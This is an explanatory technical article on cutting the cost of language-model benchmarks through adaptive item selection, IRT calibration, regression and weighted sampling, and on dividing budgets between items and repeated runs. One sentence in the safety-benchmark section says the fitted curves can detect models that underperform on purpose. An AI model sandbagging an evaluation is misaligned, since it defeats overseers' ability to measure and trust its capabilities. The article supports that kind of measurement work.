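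In Li and colleagues' experiments, adaptive tests used fewer questions than random samples but were hardly more accurate. On HellaSwag, the reconstructed scores were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points after 41 adaptive questions, compared with 2.4 points after 100 random ones. On WinoGrande, another commonsense benchmark, the average error was 4.8 points after 70 adaptive questions and 4.9 points after 100 random ones.

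### Two experiments with language models

Hofmann and colleagues wanted to monitor models during training, when ability changes a great deal. At the start, a model's output is little better than random words. They fitted two-parameter curves to six benchmarks using the results of 102 models from a public leaderboard. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points in its training.

In a simulation of a model whose ability rises steadily, the most informative HellaSwag questions were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. The program's choices shifted in the same direction on a real model, OLMo1-7B, so no fixed set of 50 questions could have suited the whole run.

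The study also separates the effect of choosing questions adaptively from the effect of reporting an ability instead of a percentage. The table shows two of its measures, and lower is better for both. Rank error is the gap between a model's actual rank and the rank predicted from a different benchmark of the same skill. Jitter is how much measured performance moves up and down between successive points in training, relative to its overall change.

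| Measure | Questions | Random, as accuracy | Random, as ability | Adaptive, as ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Jitter | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Jitter | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With ten questions, both changes reduce the rank error. With 500, adaptive choice barely reduces the rank error further, but it still cuts the jitter by more than half. Adaptive choice is therefore more useful to someone following a single model through training than to someone who wants a ranking and can run hundreds of questions.

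Adaptive choice also avoids defective questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive sets.

Li and colleagues built ATLAS for finished models. They used responses from more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks, calibrated the questions on 90% of the models and tested the loop on the rest. They chose the three-parameter curve, which has a floor for guessing, so they use the general form of Fisher information for a pass-or-fail item. This is the squared slope of P, divided by P(1 − P). They estimate ability with the average of the updated distribution, which is more stable than its peak after only a few responses.

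In the best-known result, ATLAS used an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 questions when set to stop at a standard error of 0.1. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the questions by 0.157 on average. A random set of 100 questions gave an error of 0.240.

The error of 0.157 is respectable for 41 questions, but it is about twice as large as the stopping rule implies. With a standard error of 0.1 and normally distributed errors, estimates should be off by about 0.08 on average. Part of the gap may arise because ATLAS used a different method to estimate ability from the full set. The standard error is also calculated as if the fitted curves were exact. Reaching 0.1 with 41 questions requires an average of about 2.4 units of information per question, and therefore discriminations above 3. If calibration overestimated some of these discriminations, the true standard error was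 larger than the program calculated.

Loosening the stopping rule hardly changed the error. At a threshold of 0.3, the tests stopped at the 30-question minimum and the error was 0.165. An evaluator who reads the threshold as a guarantee of accuracy would wrongly conclude that the stricter test was three times as precise as the looser one.

Li and colleagues also show that ability and accuracy can rank models differently. Two models both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first did better on the harder questions. Depending on the benchmark, between 23% and 31% of the models moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy, though ten places is a small change among over 3,000 models.

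### More than one ability

The loop so far assumes that all the items measure the same thing. That assumption can fail, as it did when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors with fairly clear interpretations in their eight safety benchmarks. They studied 192 chat models and 5,255 items, and searched for factors using the 134 models with complete results.

- Refusal strictness covers three benchmarks of harmful requests, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, whose abilities have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answers to harmless requests, belongs to the same factor with the sign reversed.
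- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.01, so knowing how readily a model refuses tells an evaluator nothing about how truthful it is.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and a set of health questions. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.65.

An average over the eight benchmarks would count refusal several times, and a developer could raise that average by making a model refuse more requests of every kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score. Another version of their statistical check favoured two factors, and they say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three.

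They then ran the loop on each benchmark separately, using three quarters of the models for calibration and the rest for testing. About ten adaptive items, 97% to 99% fewer than in the full benchmarks, were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with errors 18% to 34% lower than those from ten random items. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items, and at 50 items random sampling did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The large reductions therefore apply to quick checks, such as comparing versions of a model during development. The same fitted curves can also be used to spot models that underperform on purpose.

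### Choosing for the predictions that matter

Krumdick and colleagues measure several abilities with a single test instead of running a separate test for each. In their model, every item depends on a general ability, and items differ in how much they depend on three others. Each item has a list of numbers k, called loadings, that measure how much it depends on each ability.

Their V-optimal rule, which aims at the best predictions on a set of target items, uses two matrices. C describes the current uncertainty: its diagonal holds the variance of each ability estimate, and its other entries show how the errors go together. M describes the targets, and is the sum of a²kkᵀ over the target items. (The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so kkᵀ is a table of products and kᵀk a single number.)

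For one target item, the variance of the predicted log-odds is a²kᵀCk. Adding this up over all the targets gives the sum of the diagonal entries of MC, which is the quantity to reduce. A run of a candidate item with pass probability P reduces it by

s = w a² cᵀMc / (1 + w a² kᵀc)

where k and a belong to the candidate, w = P(1 − P) and c = Ck. The vector c shows how far a surprising result on the candidate would shift each ability estimate, and cᵀMc measures how much those shifts matter for the targets. The denominator allows for the fact that one run cannot remove more uncertainty than there is. Krumdick and colleagues calculate s for every unused item, run the item with the highest value, update C and repeat.

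In a small example, nine of ten target items depend only on a first ability and the tenth only on a second. The two abilities start with variance 1 and no correlation, and all items have a = 1 and a pass probability of one half. A candidate item that measures the first ability scores 0.25 × 9 / 1.25 = 1.8, and one that measures the second scores 0.2. The rule therefore selects nine items in a row for the first ability. Its variance is then 0.31, and another item on it would score 0.198, which is below 0.2, so the tenth item measures the second ability. D-optimality ignores the target items, so it would have alternated between the two abilities from the start.

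Items also differ in cost. For GPT-4o, a question about faulty tables of data costs 60 times as much to run as an MMLU question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divide s by the item's expected tokens, which they estimate by averaging over earlier models. The table question then has to be 60 times as informative as the MMLU question to be chosen over it. With this change, 22,000 tokens were enough to bring the error below seven percentage points, while random selection needed almost 400,000. Choosing only the cheapest items gave poor estimates, because cheap questions often carry little information.

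The seven-point figure comes from repeated splits, each with 55 models for calibration and ten for testing. Going from 16 items to 128 only brought the average error below six points. Part of the error comes from noise in the target scores. Each task's score is based on 128 questions, so chance alone can produce an average error of up to about 3.5 points, which no choice of test items can remove.

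When Krumdick and colleagues chose all the items in advance, a model with a single ability did about as well as their model with several abilities in tests of up to 32 items. With 1,024 items, a regression fitted separately for each target task did better than both. Choosing each item based on earlier responses improved the results except in the longest tests.

### An agent under development

The experiments so far compare many models on public questions. She and Lin studied a more ordinary situation, a company repeatedly testing new versions of its own product. The product is an AI agent developed at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run.

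The experiment used the records of 574 benchmark runs over 52 days. The first 287 runs were for calibration and the later 287 for testing, so the methods had to predict the results of later versions from earlier ones. For the fixed set, the questions were sorted by difficulty, the list was cut into equal slices, and the middle question of each slice was chosen. The table gives the average error of the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

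| Questions run | Random | Fixed set | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Adaptive testing with a single ability did worse than random sampling at every budget up to 75 questions. It used the simplest response curve, with equal discrimination for all questions, and predicted hundreds of unseen results from one ability estimate. This approach probably fails when a new version of the agent gets better at one kind of question and worse at another. Adaptive testing with several abilities, which chose questions by D-optimality, was the most accurate method throughout.

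The savings are much smaller than on the public benchmarks. Reducing the error to 1.03 points took 200 of the 519 questions, or 38.5% of a full run. One reason is that the pool is small. Another is that the developers want to detect small changes between similar versions, so an error of several points would be useless to them.

She and Lin nevertheless put the fixed sets into use, because an adaptive program has to wait for each response before choosing the next question, while the company's system runs many questions at once. With a fixed set, developers also know the workload in advance and can compare two versions question by question to find out what broke. At 200 questions, the fixed set is about 0.4 points less accurate than adaptive selection. It also worked on other agents without new calibration. On 299 runs from five other families, its error at 200 questions was 1.47 points, against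 1.86 for random sampling.

All of this comes from one company and one benchmark, and She and Lin have not released the questions or the results. They point out that they measured only average error and ranking. They did not measure how often the short test misses a real drop in quality, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to release a new version.

### When the best items leak

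Because an item's information grows with the square of its discrimination, a program that always picks the most informative item keeps choosing from the same small part of the pool. If it also starts from the same estimate every time, every model gets the same first question, as happened in the experiments of Hofmann and colleagues. A developer would benefit most from having these frequently chosen questions in a model's training data, whether by accident or on purpose.

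A leaked question also distorts the score more in a short test than in a full run of the benchmark. Suppose the model in the earlier example had memorized the answer to the third question and passed it, but still failed the fourth. Its estimated ability would rise from 0.73 to 1.28, and its reconstructed score from 91% to 96%. In a full run, the same leak would add one point.

The usual first remedy is to accept slightly less information in exchange for more varied items. Li and colleagues choose at random among the five most informative items at each step. With this rule, two models' tests had between 11% and 23% of their items in common, and no benchmark had an item exposure rate above 12%. In a pool of thousands, the fifth-best item is usually almost as informative as the best, so little information is lost. The loss would be serious in the 100-question example, because only four of the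 questions are both difficult and discriminating. Testing programmes for people also cap how often any item may appear, and retire items that have appeared too often.

Another remedy is to keep the pool secret. Zheng and colleagues used medical questions from a national examination that are not public, so they are less likely to be in a model's training data. If the evaluator sends the questions to a model on its developer's servers, the developer could keep a copy, so the pool may not stay secret. A secret pool also has to contain questions of the right difficulty. More than 40,000 medical students supplied the responses used to calibrate the Zheng pool, and its difficulties run from −1.11 to 1.44, most of them close to 0. For a model far above the average student, even the most informative question would be too easy to measure the model's ability well.

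## Errors in calibration, and the comparison with random samples

An adaptive test treats the difficulty and discrimination of each item as known, but they are estimated from the responses of earlier test-takers. Zheng and colleagues had data from more than 40,000 medical students. An evaluator who calibrates items on language models often has a few hundred models at most, many of them closely related. A program that selects highly discriminating items tends to pick those whose discrimination was overestimated, so the errors do not simply average out.

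### Fitting curves to earlier models

Calibration starts from a table of passes and fails, with a row for each model and a column for each item. If the evaluator knew the models' abilities, they could fit each item separately and fairly easily by finding the curve that makes its passes and fails most probable. But the abilities are unknown too, so marginal maximum likelihood, a standard method in educational testing, averages over their possible values.

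1. Assume that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and start from rough guesses of the item parameters.
2. For each model, calculate how probable each level of ability is, given its responses and the current item parameters.
3. Refit every item's curve, counting each model at every level of ability in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the item parameters stop changing.

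Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated their safety benchmarks by this method, then held the item parameters fixed and estimated each model's ability. They estimated a difficulty and a discrimination for each of 5,067 usable items, or 10,134 parameters in all, but had at most 192 pass-or-fail results per item.

An item's discrimination is hard to estimate precisely from few models. For an item with discrimination 1 and difficulty in the middle of a bell curve of abilities, the standard error of the estimated discrimination would be about 0.48 with 30 models, 0.19 with 192 and 0.05 with 3,000, even if the evaluator knew every ability exactly. With 30 models, the estimate could easily come out at 0.5 or 1.5. Adding items to the benchmark hardly helps, because each new item adds two more unknown parameters.

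The 192 models are also less varied than 192 unrelated models would be. They came from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and models with a common base or common training data tend to pass and fail the same items more often than their abilities explain. If they fell into 24 families of eight, with a correlation of 0.3 between the unexplained parts of the responses within a family, they would determine an item's parameters about as well as 62 unrelated models.

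A different problem arises when the models' abilities bunch together. If all the models are near one level, an item's record yields only a pass rate, and the evaluator cannot separate the item's difficulty from its discrimination. (For the same reason, runs at a single difficulty cannot separate a system's ability from its slope.) Bunching is common near the top of leaderboards. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) cite the poor separation of top models as one reason to doubt that benchmarks reflect real capability. A large group of weak models and a small group of strong ones also does not fit the bell curve that step 1 assumes.

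Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, measured how much these conditions matter. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated tables of responses under three common response models. Because they had chosen the true values, they could check how well an estimation method recovered them. They compared four methods across 18,000 combinations of conditions:

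- marginal maximum likelihood
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameter values
- variational inference, which replaces the exact distribution of the parameters with a simpler one that is quicker to calculate
- a pair of neural networks, one for the models and one for the items, of the kind that Zhou and colleagues proposed.

The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that were fast enough could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. An evaluator with a large benchmark and a small set of models with unevenly distributed abilities therefore can't safely rely on any of the four methods. Real benchmarks may well be harder, because the simulated responses came from IRT models.

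*Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) used variational inference because marginal maximum likelihood could not handle its larger data sets. It first compared the two methods on existing human responses, using the Rasch model, which assumes that all items discriminate equally. The comparison therefore tested whether the methods agreed about difficulty, but it did not test estimates of discrimination, which matter most for choosing items.

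### How selection finds the errors

Suppose an evaluator calibrates 1,000 items on ten models, five with ability −1 and five with ability 1. All the items are identical, with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, so no choice of items is better than any other. Each strong model passes a given item with probability 0.73, and each weak model fails it with the same probability. The chance that all five strong models pass a given item and all five weak ones fail it is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4.4%.

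About 44 of the 1,000 items will therefore divide the models perfectly by luck. A steeper curve always fits these items better, so the maximum likelihood estimate of their discrimination is infinite. A program that selects the most informative items will choose these first, though they are no better than the rest.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a prior that makes extreme values less probable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on discrimination, so that its logarithm is normally distributed, and a normal prior on the item's intercept, which is the term −ab in the response curve's exponent, aθ − ab.

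With a prior on the logarithm of a that has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the most probable value of the logarithm for the 44 lucky items corresponds to a discrimination of about 1.9. If an item had perfectly divided 100 models, half at each ability, the estimated discrimination would be about 4.3. This higher estimate is reasonable, because an ordinary item would almost never divide that many models perfectly by chance.

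The prior reduces the exaggeration, but 1.9 is still nearly twice the true discrimination, and the program still chooses the 44 items first. If it used 25 of them whose difficulty matched a new model's ability, it would calculate a standard error of 0.21. Given the items' true discrimination, no unbiased estimate could have a standard error below 0.40.

The estimate would also shift. When the fitted curves are too steep, a modest surplus of passes implies only a very small advantage over the items' difficulty, so a model that is really 0.5 units above that difficulty would be estimated at only about 0.27 units above it.

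Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked for this effect in their own data. They split the models at random into two halves and fitted the curves to each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and looked up their discrimination in the other. They averaged the results over ten random splits.

| Benchmark | Discrimination kept, without priors | With priors |
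|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

An item's information at its own difficulty is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so an item that keeps 28% of its discrimination keeps only about 8% of the information it seemed to have, and one that keeps 68% keeps about 46%. Even with priors, the AdvBench items that looked best therefore provided less than half the information estimated from the fit.

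The test has two weaknesses, which bias it in opposite directions. Each fit used only half the models, so a fit to all of them should be more stable than these figures indicate. But a prior draws the estimates from both halves towards the same value, so some of the improved agreement is automatic. For example, a prior strong enough to force every discrimination to 1 would score 100%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that the priors left most of the parameters unchanged, which suggests that this effect is not the main explanation for the improvement.

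An evaluator with enough models can correct the exaggeration more directly by using half of the models to choose the items and the other half to re-estimate the items' parameters. The new estimates are noisier, but the luck that got an item chosen no longer inflates its estimated discrimination.

### A stronger version of random sampling

Calibration this fragile raises the question of whether careful selection beats picking items at random. The savings reported for adaptive tests are mostly measured against a random sample, and they depend on how the evaluator estimates the full score from that sample. The evaluator can take the plain average of the results, or can use earlier models to learn how results on those items relate to the full score.

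Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results from at least 84 models on each. For each benchmark, they treated a random three quarters of the models as earlier models and the rest as new ones. Each method could use the new models' results on only 50 items. They repeated this 100 times and measured the average distance between the estimated and true scores. The table compares three of the methods with the plain average of 50 random items.

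| How the method chose items | How it estimated the score | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Regression | 37.2% |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Regression | 42.1% |
| By clustering | IRT predictions combined with a weighted average | 29.9% |

The regression predicts a model's full score from a weighted sum of its 50 results. It is a ridge regression, which penalises large weights to avoid overfitting to a few earlier models. With items chosen at random, it did better than the more elaborate IRT method. Picking the best of 10,000 random sets helped only slightly more. When new models resemble the earlier ones, most of the benefit therefore comes from how the evaluator converts results into a score rather than from the choice of items.

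The safety study's comparison was similarly fair. For each test length, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drew 100 random sets of items and applied the same regression to them as to the chosen items, so a better conversion could not explain the difference. Adaptive choice still helped at ten items but had lost most of its advantage by 50. This fits fairly well with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who used 50 items throughout.

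Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, agree that the conversion matters most but give more credit to the choice of items. They improved existing methods by replacing only the final step with kernel ridge regression, which can give weight to pairs of questions as well as single ones. Passing both of two particular questions may be more informative about a model than the two passes considered separately.

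They then chose the questions with an older statistical technique, minimum redundancy maximum relevance. Each question gets a relevance, the mutual information between its results and the full score across earlier models. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The program starts with the most relevant question, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

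relevance / average mutual information with the questions already chosen

Suppose two questions each share 0.5 bits with the full score, but one shares 0.4 bits on average with the questions already chosen and the other only 0.1. Dividing the first figure by the second gives values of 1.25 and 5, so the program adds the second question. A standard IRT model with one ability cannot make this distinction because it assumes that results on different items are independent once the ability is known. It therefore counts two near-copies of a question as two separate pieces of evidence.

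With 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, this method predicted scores more accurately than the others that Bowyer and colleagues tested, including the random sets with regression that Zhang and colleagues had proposed as a strong baseline. It performed poorly when there were very few earlier models, as expected, because mutual information, like discrimination, is hard to estimate reliably from a handful of passes and fails.

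### Models stronger than any before

All these comparisons split the models at random, so the new models are about as capable as the earlier ones. But evaluators usually care most about a model that is better than any they have tested.

Calibration provides very little information about the items needed to measure such a model. Suppose 20 earlier models all have ability 0, and two items both have discrimination 1.5 but difficulties of 3 and 6. All 20 models would fail the easier item with probability 80%, and the harder one with probability over 99%. Usually, then, all 20 fail both items, and the evaluator cannot tell from these results which is harder. But a new model with ability 4 would pass the easier item 82% of the time and the harder one 5% of the time.

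Before calibration, evaluators often delete items on which the models' results don't vary, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did. This is sensible for describing the models already tested, but an item that all of them failed may be the right one for measuring the next model.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison, using the weaker models as the earlier models and the top performers as the new ones. Most methods no longer beat the plain average of a random sample. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, the regression on random items had more than halved the error when the earlier models covered the whole range of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues used only earlier models with accuracy below 80%, the regression still worked for new models below 80% but was substantially worse for those above.

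Bowyer and colleagues also fitted methods on weaker models and tested them on the strongest 30%. Random sampling beat all but one of the methods.

The methods' errors seem to come more from a new model's dissimilarity to earlier models than from its strength. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each new model's results matched those of the earlier models, item by item, and found that the methods made larger errors when the match was weaker. The error of the plain average was unrelated to the match, because the plain average uses no data from earlier models.

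Some more recent results are less discouraging. In Bayesian active selection, the evaluator keeps a probability distribution over the missing results, runs the item expected to narrow the estimate of the full score most, and then updates the distribution. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) contrasts the findings of Zhang and colleagues with those of *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026). It reports that the Bayesian method can estimate the full score more accurately than the average of a random sample on stronger models, and can also determine how many items to run. So selection does not have to fail on stronger models, though one method's success doesn't show that the others work.

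Prediction from whole benchmarks also seems to work for new models. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for most of the pattern in the scores. For each of 27 newly released models, they fitted their method only to data from before the release, gave it five of the new model's scores, and predicted the rest. The median error was 4.83 percentage points, not much more than the 4.6 points for scores hidden at random.

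This test is easier than the one in Zhang and colleagues, because five complete benchmark scores contain far more data than 50 items and a newly released model is not always stronger than every earlier one. Half of the errors were also larger than 4.83 points, which would be too large for an evaluator who has to tell two good models apart. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list the availability of similar models among the factors that make a prediction trustworthy.

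### Improving the sample without fitted curves

A different response is to keep the plain average and look for a better sample. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, begin with the reason why a random sample sometimes goes badly wrong. If it happens to contain too many easy items, it flatters every model at once. They call the average error across models the common shift, and its standard deviation is

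s = c σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Here M is the number of models, σ is the standard deviation of one model's results across items, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results. The factor c is √((N − k) / (k(N − 1))) for a sample of k items out of N.

For 100 items from a benchmark of 1,000, with σ = 0.4, ρ = 0.3 and 100 models, c is 0.095 and s is 2.1 percentage points. About one random sample in 18 therefore shifts the average score by more than four points. If the models' results were uncorrelated, s would be 0.4 points. Adding models barely reduces s, because the same items tend to be easy for all of them.

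An error that shifts all models' scores in the same direction distorts the scores more than the rankings. If a sample raises every model's score by four points, the ranking doesn't change. But a developer who compares a new model's score on the sample with an old model's score on the full benchmark would overestimate the new model's improvement by four points.

The method that Ling and colleagues propose, BestRand, tries to avoid unrepresentative samples:

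1. Draw a large random pool of items and run a few cheap models, called probes, on all of it.
2. Draw many random samples from the pool. This costs no further runs.
3. Keep the sample on which the probes' average scores come closest to their averages on the whole pool.
4. Run the model of interest on that sample and report its plain average.

The table gives the average error in percentage points over six sample sizes, from 2% to 50% of a benchmark. Anchor Points groups items by how earlier models responded to them and takes a central item from each group. TinyBenchmarks adds IRT predictions to a similar scheme.

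| Benchmarks | Random | BestRand | TinyBenchmarks | Anchor Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 text | 3.47 | 2.92 | 3.65 | 6.52 |
| 16 multimodal | 3.24 | 2.87 | 3.40 | 6.53 |
| 10 agent | 6.14 | 5.43 | 6.27 | 8.26 |

BestRand's errors were 11% to 16% lower than those of a plain random sample. Very roughly, an evaluator would gain as much by running a third more random items. The gain is modest but takes little extra effort, and because the method reports a plain average, it doesn't depend on a regression that could be wrong for a stronger model. Ling and colleagues also report that errors fell by an average of 21.8% when the models differed from the probes in score range, family or date.

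TinyBenchmarks did slightly worse than random sampling here, whereas the IRT method from the same earlier work cut the error by 29.9% in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. One possible reason is the number of earlier models available for fitting, since a method that needs many of them can do very well or very badly depending on how many the experimenter supplies. Zhang and colleagues had at least 63 on every benchmark.

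For AI agents there may be hardly any earlier results, and running a single task can cost dollars. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared random sampling with 13 selection strategies that use only the task descriptions and their metadata, on ten agent benchmarks. One strategy, Category Partition, which the paper adapted from software testing, groups tasks by features such as the code repository, text length and whether the text mentions an error, then takes one task from each group in turn. When the evaluator ran 20% of the tasks, this strategy had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks.

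In one example, running 100 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified reduced the cost of testing GPT 5.2 Codex from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points. This single example is weak evidence for the method, because a random sample of 100 problems would come as close about one time in six for an agent with a success rate of about 73%.

In the same study, a language model judged which tasks looked hardest, and the agent ran those first. The agent failed 53.0% of them, compared with 27.4% of a random sample. Choosing tasks this way is very useful for a developer who wants failures to study, but an evaluator who averaged the results would estimate the success rate at 47% instead of about 73%.

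### Weighting by the chance of selection

An evaluator can favour some items and still estimate the full score without bias by selecting items at random with known probabilities and dividing each result by its item's probability of selection. Importance sampling uses the same weighting for very rare failures. An ability estimate does not need this weighting if the fitted curves are right, because the curves already account for the items' difficulty.

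For n independent draws from N items, where item i has chance pᵢ at each draw and yᵢ is its result, the weighted estimate is

(1/n) Σ yᵢ / (N pᵢ)

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. On its own it can be very noisy, and a prediction model can help. Augmented inverse-probability weighting starts from the predicted score on the whole benchmark and uses the actual runs only to correct it. If mᵢ is the predicted pass probability of item i, the estimate is

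average of m over all N items + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ) / (N pᵢ)

Suppose a benchmark has four items and the evaluator can run only one. The model would pass A, B and C and fail D, so its true score is 75%. The evaluator is fairly sure how the model would do on A and B, so it gives each a 10% chance of being drawn, and gives C and D 40% each. The last three columns show what the evaluator would report after drawing each item.

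| Item drawn | Chance | Result | Predicted pass rate | Plain | Weighted | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | pass | 95% | 100% | 250% | 81% |
| B | 10% | pass | 90% | 100% | 250% | 94% |
| C | 40% | pass | 60% | 100% | 63% | 94% |
| D | 40% | fail | 30% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Average over draws | | | | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Standard deviation (points) | | | | 49 | 92 | 21 |

For example, if C is drawn, the augmented estimate starts from the average prediction of 68.75%. The model passed C, which had a predicted pass rate of 60%, so the correction adds 0.4 / (4 × 0.4), or 25 points, giving an estimate of about 94%.

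Without weights, the estimate averages 60% instead of the true 75%, however many draws the evaluator makes. Weighting removes this bias, but the weighted estimate has a standard deviation of 92 points, more than twice the 43 points from drawing one of the four items with equal chances and no predictions. The augmented estimate is also unbiased, and its standard deviation is less than half that of the equal-chance draw. With 100 draws instead of one, all these standard deviations would be a tenth as large.

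Now suppose that the predictions come from much weaker models and are too low, at 50% for A and B and 10% for C and D. An evaluator who relied on them would expect a score of 30%. The augmented estimate still averages 75%, but its standard deviation rises to 49 points, slightly higher than if the evaluator had ignored the predictions and drawn with equal chances. A bad prediction model therefore makes this estimate less precise, whereas it would introduce a bias in an ordinary regression.

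The augmented method was the exception in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where it reliably beat the plain average even for stronger models. They drew 50 items with equal chances and fitted a separate regression for each new model, which predicted its result on an item from the earlier models' results on that item. With equal chances, their estimate becomes

sample average + ((N − n)/N) × (average prediction for items not run − average prediction for items run)

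If a model passes 70% of 50 items from a benchmark of 1,000, and the regression's predictions average 68% for those 50 and 64% for the rest, the sample was probably too easy by about four points. The corrected estimate is 70 + 0.95 × (64 − 68), or 66.2%. The same 50 results are used both to fit the regression and to correct its estimate, so a small bias can remain, but it disappears as the sample grows.

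How much this helps depends on the correlation between predicted and actual results. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, the variance can fall by a fraction up to about the square of that correlation. A correlation of 0.8 can therefore reduce the standard error by 40%, 0.5 by 13%, and 0.2 by only 2%. Results are hard to predict for a model unlike any earlier one, which explains why Zhang and colleagues found modest gains overall and smaller ones as new models differed more from earlier ones.

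Unequal selection chances can reduce precision as well as increase it. The best chances for the augmented estimate are proportional to the expected size of the prediction error, which is √(P(1 − P)) when the predictions are accurate. These chances are highest for items with a pass probability near one half, as in an adaptive test. Without a prediction model, the best chances are proportional to √P, because a fail adds nothing to the sum whatever its weight. An evaluator who favours uncertain items and then applies only the weights therefore samples too few of the easy items that make up most of a good score, as happened in the example that gave estimates of 250%.

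The most damaging case is an item with a tiny chance of selection and an unexpected result. The evaluator can limit the damage by making each draw from the preferred selection probabilities with an 80% chance, and otherwise choosing among all items with equal probability. No item's weight can then be more than five times what it would be if every draw used equal probabilities.

This also ensures that every item has some chance of being chosen, without which the weights would be useless. A standard adaptive test breaks that condition at every step, since it always runs the most informative item. Category Partition breaks it too, because it takes the longest task in each group first. It also takes one task per group whatever the group's size, so small groups have too much influence on the average. Picking at random within each group, and weighting each group by its share of the benchmark, would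 remove the bias. It would also give the evaluator a standard error to report, as long as every group supplied at least two tasks.

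## Dividing a budget between items, repeated runs, conditions and models

Most of the calculations so far assume that one run is enough to determine an item's result. But language models' outputs are partly random, so an agent may finish a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to use each run to test a new item or to repeat an old one. The evaluator also has to divide the budget among test conditions, such as different wordings of the prompt, and sometimes among models.

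### New items or repeated runs

If a system passes an item with probability p, the variance of a single run of that item is p(1 − p). W is the average of this variance over all items. The items also differ in p, and B is the variance of p between them. With n randomly chosen items and r runs of each, the variance of the average score is

B/n + W/(nr)

Repeating runs reduces only the second term. The table uses B = 0.15 and W = 0.10.

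| Items | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.092 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.087 |

The first three rows all use 100 runs, and the plan with the most items is the best. Even unlimited runs on 20 items are worse than one run on each of 100 items, because the 20 may be easier or harder than the population they come from.

The B/n term disappears if the target is the score on a fixed benchmark and the evaluator can run every item, because differences between items then add no sampling error. With W = 0.10, a total of 100 runs gives a standard error of 0.032 whether the benchmark has 100 items or 20.

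On a fixed benchmark, repeating some items more than others also helps. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) recommends Neyman allocation, which gives each item runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. Items with pass probabilities of 50%, 90% and 99% would get runs in the ratio 5 to 3 to 1. The evaluator doesn't know these probabilities, so they first run every item a few times and use the results to divide the rest of the budget.

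Using an item's first runs to decide how many more it gets can bias its score. If a model has a 90% chance of passing an item, it passes the first three runs 73% of the time. The item's estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no more runs and keeps a score of 100%. If the model fails once, the item gets more runs, which bring its score back towards 90%. With a large second stage, the item's expected score is about 97%. The evaluator can avoid this bias by giving every item some runs in the second stage and scoring only those.

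### The best number of repeats

A new item often costs much more than another run. For a long agent task, someone has to write the task, check the grader and pay people to attempt it. The number of repeats that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget is

r = √((cost of a new item / cost of a run) × (W/B))

If a new item costs 24 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per item is √(24 × 0.10/0.15), or four. Suppose a run costs $10, a new item costs $240, and the budget is $28,000. Four runs on each of 100 items give a standard error of 0.042, while one run on each of 112 items gives 0.047. Two or eight runs per item both give 0.043, so the number of runs only needs to be roughly right. If the items already exist and cost nothing, the formula gives zero, which in practice means running as many items as possible once each.

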